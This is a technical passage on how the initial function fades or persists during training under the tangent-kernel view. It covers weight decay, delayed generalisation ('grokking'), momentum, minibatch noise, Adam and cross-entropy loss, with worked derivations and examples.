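Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested this on two artificial tasks, with targets $\sin x+0.5\sin5x+0.2\sin20x$ and $\sin x+0.3\cos7x-0.2\sin15x$. They trained a network on the first task and used its predictions as $m$ for the second. The test error on the second task was lower than from a zero start for every training set size, and the advantage was largest with 20 or fewer examples.

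The two targets share the slow wave $\sin x$, which makes up most of the second target. Over whole periods, the second target has a mean square of 0.565, and its difference from the first has a mean square of 0.21. A model that has learned the first task perfectly therefore starts the second with little more than a third of the mean squared error of a model that predicts zero. The difference consists only of fast waves, which are harder to learn, so the gain comes from not having to learn the slow wave again. If the tasks had shared only the fast waves, a few examples could not have supplied them, and the model could have got them only by starting from the first task.

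Ordinary fine-tuning also starts from a useful function, that of a pretrained network, but it changes the kernel too, because the slopes at the pretrained parameters differ from those at random ones. The shifted network changes only the starting function, so the experiment isolates the effect of a good $f_0$.

The part of the initial function that training never removes is useful in some applications. For example, a program that learns by trial and error has to decide when to try actions whose reward it does not know. If its reward model initially predicts a high reward for every action, training corrects the predictions for the actions it has tried and for similar ones. Its predictions for other actions stay high, so the program still has a reason to try them.

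## What does weight decay change?

Without weight decay, training under the linear equation fits every label it can and does not change the part of the initial function that the training inputs leave undetermined. Weight decay changes both results. It adds a penalty on the parameters to the loss, so every gradient step also pulls each parameter slightly toward a reference value, usually zero or, less commonly, the parameter's value before training. Decay toward zero erases the initial function everywhere, while decay toward the starting parameters preserves some of it even on the training inputs.

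### Decay toward zero

The penalised loss is $\tfrac12\|u-y\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Its gradient has the extra term $\lambda\theta$. If the model is linear in its parameters, multiplying this term by the features of $x$ gives $\lambda f(x)$, and gradient flow becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x)=-\eta\big[K(x,X)(u-y)+\lambda f(x)\big].$$

On the training inputs this reads $du/dt=-\eta(K+\lambda I)u+\eta Ky$. The driving term is the same as before, and $K+\lambda I$ replaces $K$ in the homogeneous part. The integrating factor gives

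$$u_t=e^{-\eta(K+\lambda I)t}\,u_0+\left(I-e^{-\eta(K+\lambda I)t}\right)K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

With weight decay $\lambda$, the initial output in a mode with eigenvalue $\kappa$ fades at the rate $\eta(\kappa+\lambda)$, slightly faster than without it. The output converges to $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$ times the label component, so the model no longer reproduces its labels exactly. For gradient descent, the decay factor after $k$ steps is $(1-\eta(\kappa+\lambda))^k$ instead of an exponential, and the learning rate must stay below $2/(\kappa_{\max}+\lambda)$.

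With weight decay, the weights on the initial function and on the labels no longer add up to the identity. The remainder, which grows to $\lambda/(\kappa+\lambda)$ in each mode, is the weight on an output of zero. It is negligible in modes with $\kappa$ far above $\lambda$ and approaches 1 in modes with $\kappa$ far below it. For the two nearly identical photographs with different labels, decay with $\lambda=0.01$ cuts the half-life of the slow mode from almost 1,400 steps to 126, but the mode settles at only 9% of the difference between the labels.

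This selectivity limits the memorising of wrong labels. In the group of ten photographs with one wrong label, the shared pattern has eigenvalue 10.1 and the patterns that distinguish the photographs have eigenvalue 0.1. After unlimited training, the predictions are:

| $\lambda$ | Mislabelled photograph | Correctly labelled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
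| 10 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

For any $\lambda$ above about 0.13, the prediction for the mislabelled photograph keeps the correct sign however long training lasts. Early stopping achieves the same only if training ends before the sign flips. Weight decay also shrinks the correct predictions, by more than half at $\lambda=10$.

The predictions on other inputs follow from splitting the parameters into two parts. One part is a weighted sum of the training inputs' features, and the training outputs determine it completely. The other part is perpendicular to all those features. The errors on the training set exert no force on it, so only the decay acts, and it shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. For any input,

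$$f_t(x)=K(x,X)K^{-1}u_t+e^{-\eta\lambda t}\Big[f_0(x)-K(x,X)K^{-1}u_0\Big].$$

The remnant in brackets, which is permanent without weight decay, now shrinks at the rate $\eta\lambda$ whatever the kernel and the data. The prediction tends to the kernel ridge regression solution $K(x,X)(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, which does not depend on the initial function.

### Decay toward the starting parameters

If the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ instead, the extra term in the equation becomes $\lambda(f(x)-f_0(x))$. The training outputs then end at

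$$u_\infty=K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y+\lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}u_0 ,$$

a weighted average in every mode. The labels get the weight $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$ and the initial outputs get the rest. At any other input, the prediction at time $t$ is

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\left(I-e^{-\eta(K+\lambda I)t}\right)(y-u_0).$$

Where the kernel between $x$ and the training inputs is zero, the prediction stays at $f_0(x)$ for good, as it does without a penalty.

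Hu, Li and Yu proposed this penalty in 2020 for training on noisy labels. The solution shows why it can help. Let $D$ be the squared gap between the initial outputs and the clean labels along one mode, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise. The expected squared error against the clean labels ends at

$$\frac{\lambda^2D+\kappa^2\sigma^2}{(\kappa+\lambda)^2},$$

which is smallest at $\lambda=\kappa\sigma^2/D$. The minimum, $D\sigma^2/(D+\sigma^2)$, is exactly the error that early stopping reaches at its best time. In a single mode, the two methods are therefore equally good.

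With several modes, weight decay and early stopping share a difficulty, because a single penalty or stopping time has to work for all of them. Take the earlier example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and noise of 0.3. If the clean labels lie along the fast mode, $\lambda=0.1$ gives an expected error of 0.083, the same as stopping at the best time, compared with 0.18 without a penalty. If they lie along the slow mode, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.001 and the error only falls to 0.172.

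A single $\lambda$ is best for every mode if $D$ is proportional to $\kappa$, that is, if the initial function tends to be most wrong along the patterns the model learns fastest. If $D$ equals $\kappa$, the best $\lambda$ is $\sigma^2$. The Bayesian interpretation of the formula given by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues relies on this assumption. In this interpretation, the trained prediction is the mean of a Gaussian posterior whose prior has mean $f_0$ and covariance $K$, and $\lambda$ acts as the label-noise variance. However, the spread of networks trained from random starting values differs from the spread of that posterior.

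All this assumes a fixed kernel. Hu, Li and Yu assumed without proof that a wide network stays close to its linearisation under the penalty, and several later papers did the same, according to Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues. The existing proofs for wide networks did not cover this case because they bound how far the parameters move by showing that the residual shrinks exponentially to zero. Under a penalty, the outputs do not reach the labels, so the residual does not shrink to zero.

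Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues closed this gap by following the gradient of the penalised loss instead. The penalty adds $\lambda$ to the curvature of the loss in every direction. The curvature that comes from the network's nonlinearity shrinks like one over the square root of the width, up to a logarithmic factor, so in a wide enough network the penalty outweighs it and the gradient decays exponentially. The parameters move at a speed proportional to the gradient, so their total distance from the start stays below a constant that does not depend on the width, and the slopes barely change over such a distance. With probability close to 1, the network's predictions on inputs of bounded length differ from the linearised ones by at most order one over the square root of the width, again up to a logarithmic factor, throughout training. This holds even if the kernel matrix has zero eigenvalues,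 which the proofs without a penalty exclude.

The experiments used fully connected networks on an artificial regression task and three standard datasets, with five random starts each. As the width grew, the trained parameters and the predictions on held-out inputs moved closer to the kernel solution. The comparison required computing and inverting the kernel matrix, which took too long for larger widths and datasets.

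### Two speeds in one model

The model with one training input shows how the two penalties differ. Training has to raise the first parameter from 0.5 to the label 1. The second parameter starts at 0.8 and is unused on the training input. Let $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$.

Decay toward the starting parameters moves the training prediction to 0.995 and leaves the unused parameter at 0.8, so the test prediction ends near 1.8, as it did without a penalty. Decay toward zero moves the training prediction to 0.990. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to 0.990 by $1-0.1\cdot1.01=0.899$, which gives a half-life of 6.5 steps. Each step multiplies the unused parameter by $1-0.1\cdot0.01=0.999$, which gives a half-life of 693 steps. Suppose the true value at the test input is 1.

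| Step | Training prediction | Unused parameter | Test prediction | Squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 1.300 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.792 | 1.613 | 0.376 |
| 50 | 0.988 | 0.761 | 1.749 | 0.561 |
| 693 | 0.990 | 0.400 | 1.390 | 0.152 |
| 2,000 | 0.990 | 0.108 | 1.098 | 0.010 |
| 5,000 | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.00002 |

At step 50 the model has fitted its training label almost as well as it ever will, and its test error is six times as large as before training. The training error barely changes after that, but the test error falls almost to zero over the next few thousand steps. Researchers call this pattern grokking, or delayed generalisation. Power and colleagues introduced the term "grokking" in 2022 for small networks that learned arithmetic tables, reproducing their training examples early and answering unseen ones correctly only much later.

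In the example, the training prediction comes within 0.05 of the label after 24 steps, and the test prediction comes within 0.05 of the true value after about 2,590. Reducing $\lambda$ tenfold hardly changes the time to fit the label but extends the wait for the test prediction to about 27,500 steps. In general, a remnant of size $R$ falls below a tolerance $\tau$ after about

$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{R}{\tau}$$

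steps, while the slowest training mode settles at the rate $\eta(\kappa_{\min}+\lambda)$. The delay is long when $\lambda$ is far below $\kappa_{\min}$ and the initial function is large on the unseen inputs.

The decay improves the test prediction only because the true value is close to what the model predicts when the unused parameter is zero. If the true value were 1.8, the model would predict it almost perfectly at step 50, and then its prediction would get worse over thousands of steps. The training data is the same in both cases, so using the decay amounts to assuming that a parameter should be zero when the data doesn't determine it.

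### A proof for ridge regression

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves a theorem that makes this picture precise. A fixed linear model, the teacher, produces the labels without noise. A student with the same $m$ features starts from random parameters and trains on $n$ examples by gradient descent with decay toward zero. The fitting time is the last step at which the training loss is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, and the generalisation time is the first step at which the loss on new inputs falls below a threshold. If $m$ is sufficiently larger than $n$, the gap between the two times can be made arbitrarily large by making $\lambda$ small, because the generalisation time grows like $1/\lambda$ while the bound on the fitting time does not depend on $\lambda$. With enough examples, the loss on new inputs also eventually falls below $\varepsilon$.

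The proof splits the student's parameters in the same way as above. In the directions that the training features span, the parameters converge at a rate that depends on the smallest positive eigenvalue. In the remaining $m-n$ or more directions, they are multiplied by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. With a random start, the component of the parameters in those remaining directions has a squared length of about $(m-n)\nu^2$, where $\nu^2$ is the variance of each starting parameter. The loss on new inputs cannot become small until this component has shrunk.

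For independent Gaussian features of variance $1/m$, and with the same threshold $\varepsilon$ for both losses, the bounds are explicit:

$$t_{\text{fit}}\le\frac{n\ln(14m\nu^2/\varepsilon)}{2\eta\,\kappa_{\min}},\qquad t_{\text{gen}}\ge\frac{1}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{(m-n)\nu^2}{8m\varepsilon}.$$

The factor $n$ appears because Xu and colleagues average the loss over the examples, which divides the eigenvalues of $K$ by $n$ but leaves the penalty unchanged. In the general version of their generalisation bound, the printed denominator has $n$ where the proof has $\eta$. Their default settings are $n=100$, $m=1000$, $\eta=1$, $\nu^2=1$, $\lambda=0.0001$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The smallest eigenvalue is then about 0.47, and by their bounds fitting takes at most about 1,510 steps and generalisation at least about 11,980.

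The exact solution gives sharper estimates for these settings. Averaging over the known eigenvalue distribution for random features gives a fitting time of roughly 215 steps. After that, 900 of the 1,000 directions still have their random starting values, which produce a loss of about 0.9 on new inputs. This loss shrinks as $e^{-2\eta\lambda t}$ and reaches 0.01 after about 23,000 steps. Both estimates are consistent with the bounds, and the delay is about a hundred times the fitting time.

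Xu and colleagues varied one setting at a time in simulations and compared the measured times with the bounds:

- Weaker decay lengthened the generalisation time in proportion to $1/\lambda$.
- Fewer examples made the student fit sooner, which widened the gap.
- The number of features had little effect on either time.
- Larger starting parameters delayed both times, in proportion to the logarithm of their variance.

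These experiments show the initial function fading more than they show the student learning the teacher. The teacher's parameter vector has length 1, so with these features its outputs have a mean square of only 0.001. A model that outputs zero everywhere therefore already passes both thresholds of 0.01. From 100 examples, the student can learn about a tenth of the teacher's 1,000 directions, and its final loss on new inputs is about 0.0009, barely better than the zero model's. The guarantee that the student eventually generalises does not cover this case, since the constants in its proof require tens of millions of examples at $\varepsilon=0.01$. The bounds on the two times do not require that many examples.

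Xu and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In one set of runs, they trained only the output layer on labels from a single ReLU unit, and weaker decay again delayed generalisation. In another, they trained both layers with the zero function as the target, so the test loss measured only the network's remaining output. The times changed with the settings in the same direction as in the linear model. They also observed the delay with noisy labels, but their proof doesn't extend to that case. If the teacher lies outside what the student can represent, a very small $\lambda$ may even prevent generalisation, because the student then also fits the unexplainable part of the labels.

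The remnant explains the state the student reaches when the delay ends. Xu and colleagues point out that the student's state before the slow phase matches the result of training without weight decay from a random start, and that its final state approaches the result of training without weight decay from zero. The slow phase replaces the student's random values in the unseen directions with values near zero.

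### Momentum speeds up the slow part

Practical training usually adds momentum, which carries a fraction $\beta$ of each update into the next. The pull of the decay on an unused parameter hardly changes from step to step, so the carried-over updates pile up to about $1/(1-\beta)$ times a single one. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved this case exactly for linear models and found that the time scale of the slow part is

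$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}$$

for weak decay. With $\beta=0.9$, the half-life of the unused parameter in the example drops from 693 steps to about 62. The approximation gives 69.

The speed-up depends on how the program implements weight decay. If it adds the penalty to the loss, the pull towards zero accumulates in the momentum, and the formula holds. Many optimisers instead use decoupled decay, which shrinks the parameters directly and keeps the decay out of the momentum. An unused parameter is then multiplied by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, whatever the momentum is, and the slow part takes $1/(1-\beta)$ times as long to decay. In a linear test model with $\beta=0.95$, $\eta=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.002$, the decay rates Kim measured correspond to half-lives of 332 steps with the penalty in the loss and 6,931 steps with decoupled decay. Kim did not test this difference in a neural network.

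Kim also separates the slow directions by their effect on new inputs. The test model has 60 parameters, 20-dimensional inputs and 8 training examples. Eight directions in parameter space affect the training outputs, another 12 change predictions only on new inputs, and the other 40 change no predictions. The last two groups decay equally fast, but only the 12 matter for generalisation. To check this, Kim multiplied the component along the 12 directions by a factor $c$ after the model had fitted its labels. The training predictions stayed the same to within rounding. The time the component took to fade shifted by $480 \ln c$ steps, as the solution predicts, so tripling the component adds 527 steps.

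The slow phase may not lower the error on new inputs at every step, or at all. The error approaches that of the fully decayed model, which may be higher than the error earlier in the phase if the true function has a component in the unseen directions. Under Kim's formula, the error can fall below its final value and then rise back to it.

Kim tested a nonlinear network on addition modulo 17, where sums wrap around after 16. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units that square their input. It trained on 158 of the 289 pairs of numbers, and its starting weights were five times the standard size, which favours memorising. With $\eta=0.2$, $\lambda=0.0003$ and $\beta=0.9$, it answered all training pairs correctly after about 400 steps. Accuracy on the other pairs passed 50% only after about 7,000 steps and 90% after about 10,500.

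Kim then repeated the training with 27 combinations of learning rate, decay and momentum. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time taken to reach it grew roughly in proportion to $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$. The slope on logarithmic axes was 1.01, where 1 means exact proportionality. All runs used the same training pairs and starting weights, so the result comes from a single random draw.

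The slope shows that the decay controls the speed, but this is weak evidence for a fixed kernel, because any process driven only by the decay would slow down in the same proportion. The details fit a fixed kernel less well. The test loss approached its final level 25% more slowly than predicted. Kim also tracked the part of the weights that, judging by the slopes at step 2,000, did not affect the outputs on the training pairs. This part shrank several times more slowly than the test loss, which indicates that the slopes had rotated during the delay.

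### A delay without weight decay

A gap between the two times can appear without weight decay. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) reports one in linear regression with no penalty. The inputs have $d$ independent Gaussian entries, a linear teacher supplies the labels, and a prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold.

The gap comes from small but positive eigenvalues. A parameter error along one direction adds to the training loss in proportion to that direction's eigenvalue, which measures how much the training inputs vary along it. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so the same error adds its full amount to the test loss. If the eigenvalue is 0.01, an error that adds 1 to the test loss adds only 0.01 to the training loss. The training loss therefore drops below the threshold while errors remain in the slow modes, and the test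 loss follows later.

For a strict threshold, the difference between the two times is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\eta(1-\sqrt r)^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt r},\qquad r=\frac dn .$$

At a learning rate of 0.01, this gives 41 steps when there are ten times as many examples as dimensions, and 716 steps when there are twice as many. The delay grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1, where the smallest eigenvalue goes to zero. When $r$ is greater than 1, some eigenvalues are exactly zero, and without weight decay the test loss never falls below a fixed fraction of its initial value. Levi and colleagues find that this fraction is $1-1/r$, or a third when there are 1.5 times as many dimensions as examples.

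According to the formula for their model, adding decay halves this plateau. Decay erases the student's random starting values in the directions with eigenvalue zero, but the student still learns nothing about the teacher's values there. When there are fewer dimensions than examples, both losses stop at a small positive level, because decay keeps pulling the student away from the teacher. The test loss stops at $1/(1-r)^2$ times the level of the training loss, a factor of 100 for $r=0.9$. If the threshold lies between the two levels, the student fits the training set but never counts as generalising.

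Levi and colleagues conclude that a sudden rise in accuracy can be an artefact of counting predictions as right or wrong. The test loss falls smoothly past the threshold for a correct prediction, with no abrupt change in the model. Xu and colleagues found the same with weight decay. The loss in their linear model declines gradually, and the familiar long plateau and late rise appeared only when they measured accuracy as the share of predictions within a tolerance.

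Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) write in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that, to their knowledge, the delay between fitting and generalizing cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Levi and colleagues' model is a counterexample if fitting means bringing the training loss below a threshold, but the two results agree if it means reaching a training loss of zero. When that model has more examples than dimensions, a student with zero training loss matches the teacher everywhere. When it has more dimensions than examples, the student can reach zero training loss and still be wrong on new inputs. Gradient flow stops there, so only something outside the data term, such as weight decay, can move the student further.

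### When the decay moves the kernel

The two-speed solution is exact for models that are linear in their parameters. A neural network can satisfy the linear equation while it fits its labels but stop satisfying it during the slow phase, because decay toward zero moves the weights much farther than fitting does.

In a wide network, fitting the labels changes each weight by a tiny fraction, because the change is spread over many weights. Weight decay toward zero acts on every weight separately, so by the time the remnant of the initial function has halved, each weight that the labels do not hold in place has lost a substantial part of its starting value, whatever the width. The proof for decay toward the starting parameters does not carry over to this case, because that decay is zero at the start and grows only as the weights move away.

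The network with $m$ units from the start of the discussion of wide networks, $f(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt m}\sum a_ib_i$, makes this calculable. Without decay, its squared kernel changes only by $\frac4m(u_t^2-u_0^2)$. With decay toward zero, the same calculation gives

$$K_t^2=\frac4m\,u_t^2+e^{-4\eta\lambda t}\left(K_0^2-\frac4m\,u_0^2\right).$$

The part of the kernel that comes from the random start now fades, and a part that depends on the network's output remains. For a wide network, the initial part of $K_t$ halves after $\ln2/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$ that is 347 steps, half as long as the remnant in the linear example takes to halve. The kernel therefore changes at least as fast as the process that it should describe. With the label 3 as before and $\lambda=0.001$:

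| Units $m$ | Kernel at the start | Kernel after fitting without decay | Final kernel with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.08 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2.0008 | 0.058 |

A wider network's kernel stays stable while the network fits the label but changes more in the end. The widest network's final kernel is 34 times smaller than its initial one, because a network with more units can produce the same output with less total weight. Xu and colleagues mention a related 2025 result by Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan that weight decay can make the initial tangent kernel of a wide nonlinear network fade, leaving only a kernel that depends on the data.

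Linearising the network does not solve the problem, because the linearised network contains the initial function as an added constant that decay cannot remove. Far from the training inputs, decay instead removes the product of the initial parameter gradient and the starting parameters. In a ReLU network with two layers of weights and no biases, that product is $2f_0(x)$, so the linearised prediction would end at $-f_0(x)$. The real network would not, because the weights that determine its output there approach zero.

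Boursier and colleagues describe the slow phase without assuming a fixed kernel. For gradient flow on a general smooth loss with decay toward zero, they prove that as $\lambda$ shrinks, the path over any fixed period approaches the path without decay, which leads to a stationary point of the training loss. Such points usually form a continuous surface in parameter space. Boursier and colleagues also prove that over times of order $1/\lambda$, the parameters move along this surface in whichever direction reduces their norm fastest.

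For a model linear in its parameters, the surface is flat. The drift along it shrinks the unused parameters exponentially and leaves the kernel unchanged. For a network, the surface is generally curved, and the slopes can change during the drift. The theorem therefore extends the two time scales to networks, but not the formula for the predictions during the slow phase.

The theorem also assumes that the path without decay stays bounded, which excludes classification problems that the network can solve perfectly, because the weights would grow forever. It concerns only the parameters. A smaller parameter vector often comes with better predictions on new inputs, but the theorem does not prove that link.

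## Does the equation survive momentum, minibatches, other losses and moving targets?

The solutions so far assume full-batch gradient descent on squared error with fixed labels. Practical training usually breaks at least one of these assumptions. The equation is linear because each step is proportional to the residual and the residual is linear in the outputs. A change that keeps both properties leaves the equation linear, but it may make the initial function fade differently or even grow.

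| Change | Is the equation for the outputs still linear? | What happens to the initial function on the training inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Yes, but each step depends on the two before it | Fades, often while oscillating |
| Minibatches | Yes, with a random matrix at each step | Fades if the learning rate is small enough |
| Adam | No | Has no fixed rate of decay |
| Cross-entropy loss | No | Fades slowly, or partly remains under a penalty |
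| Temporal-difference learning | Yes, while the program's behaviour stays fixed | Fades slowly in a table, can grow if states share parameters |

### Momentum

Gradient descent with momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous parameter change to each step:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\nabla L(\theta_k)+\beta(\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}).$$

For a model that is linear in its parameters, multiplying by the feature matrix again removes the parameters:

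$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\eta K(u_k-y)+\beta(u_k-u_{k-1}).$$

The equation is still linear, and the labels still enter only through the driving term $\eta Ky$. It now links three successive outputs, so it needs two starting values. The first step is usually an ordinary gradient step.

Let $e_k$ be the error along a mode with eigenvalue $\kappa$. It obeys

$$e_{k+1}=(1+\beta-\eta\kappa)\,e_k-\beta\,e_{k-1}.$$

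Substituting $e_k=z^k$ gives the quadratic equation $z^2-(1+\beta-\eta\kappa)z+\beta=0$, with roots

$$z_\pm=\frac{1+\beta-\eta\kappa\pm\sqrt{(1+\beta-\eta\kappa)^2-4\beta}}{2}.$$

The error is a weighted sum of $z_+^k$ and $z_-^k$, so the root with the larger absolute value determines how fast the error decays in the long run. At each step, the error is a fixed multiple of the initial error, so the weights on the initial function and the labels still add up to 1.

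The expression under the square root is negative when

$$(1-\sqrt\beta)^2<\eta\kappa<(1+\sqrt\beta)^2 .$$

The roots are then a complex pair whose product is $\beta$, so each has absolute value $\sqrt\beta$. The mode oscillates around its label like a weight on a spring with friction, and the oscillation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt\beta$ per step, whatever the eigenvalue. Kim derives the same roots and gives the stability limit $\eta\kappa<2(1+\beta)$, which for $\beta$ near 1 is almost twice the limit for plain gradient descent.

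For $\beta=0.9$, modes with $\eta\kappa$ between about 0.0026 and 3.80 oscillate. The table compares half-lives in steps, and for oscillating modes it gives the half-life of the amplitude.

| $\eta\kappa$ | Plain gradient descent | Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 62 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 13 |
| 1 | error vanishes in one step | 13 |
| 3 | diverges | 13 |

Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ speeds up the slowest mode by a factor of about $1/(1-\beta)=10$, as if the learning rate were $\eta/(1-\beta)$. *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives this speed-up for small steps. Modes that were already fast slow down. At $\eta\kappa=0.1$, the output passes its label after five steps and overshoots it by 60% of the initial error at step 9. The weight on the initial function is then $-0.6$ and the weight on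 the label is $1.6$.

Momentum helps most when the eigenvalues are far apart. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, derives the best constant settings for a quadratic loss. With condition number $c=\kappa_{\max}/\kappa_{\min}$, they are

$$\eta=\frac{4}{(\sqrt{\kappa_{\min}}+\sqrt{\kappa_{\max}})^2},\qquad \beta=\left(\frac{\sqrt c-1}{\sqrt c+1}\right)^2 ,$$

and the error eventually shrinks by $(\sqrt c-1)/(\sqrt c+1)$ per step. For $c=100$ that is $9/11\approx0.818$, against $99/101\approx0.980$ for gradient descent at its best learning rate. Judging by these factors alone, momentum needs 23 steps to reduce an error to 1% and gradient descent needs 231.

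Momentum actually takes 45 steps. At these settings the two roots coincide for the modes with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, so the power $z^k$ is multiplied by a factor that grows with $k$. In the mode with the largest eigenvalue, the error grows to 3.7 times its initial size by step 4 before it shrinks. Momentum is therefore about five times faster at this accuracy, and the speedup approaches a factor of ten only for much smaller errors.

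This speed-up depends on the equation being linear. *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* (Hernanz, 2026) studies losses whose curvature varies from place to place between $\kappa_{\min}$ and $\kappa_{\max}$. For large $c$, the best constant settings guarantee a factor of about $1-8/c$ per step, compared with $1-2/c$ for gradient descent, so the gain is at most fourfold however large $c$ is. The settings that are best for quadratics can fail to converge on these losses. An exercise in Weissmann's notes uses a loss in one variable with slope $25x$ below 1, slope $x+24$ between 1 and 2, and slope $25x-24$ above 2. Its minimum is at 0, but from some starting points momentum with $\eta=1/9$ and $\beta=4/9$ cycles forever through 0.65, $-1.80$ and 2.12.

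Momentum does not change where training ends in the linear model. Every update is still a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients, so the parameters converge to the same nearest solution, and the same part of the initial function remains on unseen inputs. With weight decay, momentum makes that part decay faster by the factor discussed in the previous section.

### Minibatches

Large training sets make it expensive to use every example at every step, so practitioners compute each gradient from a small random sample called a minibatch. Suppose each minibatch holds $b$ of the $n$ examples, and multiply its gradient by $n/b$ so that it equals the full gradient on average. Let $S_k$ be the diagonal matrix with $n/b$ at the sampled examples and 0 elsewhere. Then

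$$u_{k+1}=(I-\eta KS_k)\,u_k+\eta KS_k\,y .$$

Minibatch sampling makes both the homogeneous part and the driving term random, but the equation is still linear in the outputs. The residual after $k$ steps is the initial residual multiplied by a product of random matrices, so the outputs are still a sum of $u_0$ and $y$ with matrix weights that add up to the identity.

The average of $S_k$ is the identity. If each sample is independent of the earlier ones, averaging over the samples gives

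$$\mathbb E[u_{k+1}]=(I-\eta K)\,\mathbb E[u_k]+\eta Ky ,$$

which is exactly the equation for training on all examples at once. A single run differs from this average because the order of the samples matters. Take the two-example kernel matrix with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, initial outputs $(1,0)$, labels $(0,2)$ and $\eta=0.1$, and sample one example per step. Using the first example and then the second gives the outputs $(1.04,\,0.68)$. The reverse order gives $(0.84,\,0.52)$.

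In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) treat the same effect in continuous time by running gradient flow on one batch for a while and then switching to the next. In the limit of infinite width, the tangent kernel stays constant across the switches, so a linear equation with constant coefficients holds between them. The choice and order of the batches still affect the outputs at the end of a finite run.

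The average error can also shrink while individual runs diverge. Suppose 100 examples have kernel value 1 with themselves and 0 with each other, and each step samples one of them. With $\eta=0.1$, the error averaged over runs shrinks by 10% per step. But within a run, each step multiplies the sampled example's error by $1-0.1\cdot100=-9$, so the outputs diverge. Stability requires $\eta<0.02$, one hundredth of the limit for training on all examples at once.

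For a small enough learning rate, the long-run behaviour depends on whether the model can fit every label. The random part of a step, $-\eta K(S_k-I)(u_k-y)$, is proportional to the residual. If all eigenvalues of $K$ are positive, this random part shrinks to zero with the residual. As with momentum, the model then reaches the same final function as full-batch training, whatever the order of the samples.

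If the model cannot fit every label, the errors of the individual examples cancel in the full gradient but not in a minibatch. For the photograph that appears twice, with labels 1 and 0, the full-batch output settles at 0.5. With one random copy per step and $\eta=0.05$, each step moves the output 10% of the way toward 1 or 0. The weight on the initial output after $k$ steps is $0.9^k$, which soon becomes negligible, but the output keeps fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.11. A learning rate ten times smaller reduces this to 0.035 but makes the initial function fade about ten times more slowly. Weight decay also makes minibatch noise persist, because it holds the outputs away from their labels.

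### Adam

Adam, a widely used optimiser, combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter. It divides the update of each parameter by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's past gradients. In the linear model, and leaving the momentum aside, the outputs obey

$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\eta\,\Phi D_k\Phi^\top(u_k-y),$$

where the diagonal matrix $D_k$ holds the rescaling factors. These factors depend on earlier gradients and therefore on earlier residuals. The matrix in front of the residual now depends on the outputs, and the equation is no longer linear.

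Yang and Littwin (2023) point out in *Tensor Programs IVb* that Adam's first step uses essentially only the sign of each gradient entry. In the two-example case, the first gradient is $(1,-1,-2)$. Gradient descent with $\eta=0.1$ changes the outputs by $(0,\,0.3)$, and Adam changes them by $(0,\,0.2)$. Doubling both errors would double the gradient descent change to $(0,\,0.6)$ but leave the Adam change at $(0,\,0.2)$.

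The rescaling also changes the final function. Suppose the only training input has features $(1,\,0.1)$ and label 1, and both parameters start at zero. Gradient descent moves the second parameter a tenth as far as the first and ends at $(0.99,\,0.099)$. Adam moves both equally, because it cancels the constant factor between their gradients, and ends at $(0.909,\,0.909)$. On a test input with features $(1,1)$, the prediction is 1.09 after gradient descent and 1.82 after Adam.

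Very wide networks trained with Adam can still have a kernel regime. Yang and Littwin prove that in this regime, as under gradient descent, the network follows an equation for its function alone. With Adam this equation is nonlinear, so its solutions have no fixed half-lives and do not split into a contribution from the initial function and one from the labels.

### Cross-entropy loss

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. With two classes, the model turns its output $u$ into a probability $p(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ for class 1, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct class. The slope of this loss with respect to the output is $p(u)-y$, where $y$ is 1 or 0. Gradient flow with a fixed kernel therefore gives

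$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\eta K\big(p(u)-y\big).$$

The equation has the same form as before, with $p(u)$ in place of $u$, but it is nonlinear because $p$ is a nonlinear function of the output. No finite output gives a probability of exactly 1 or 0, so the outputs keep growing in magnitude.

For a single training example with label 1 and kernel value $\kappa$, the equation has the exact solution

$$u_t+e^{u_t}=u_0+e^{u_0}+\eta\kappa t .$$

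The output grows roughly like the logarithm of training time. The initial function still fades, but far more slowly than under squared error. The table shows two models that start at 0 and 2.

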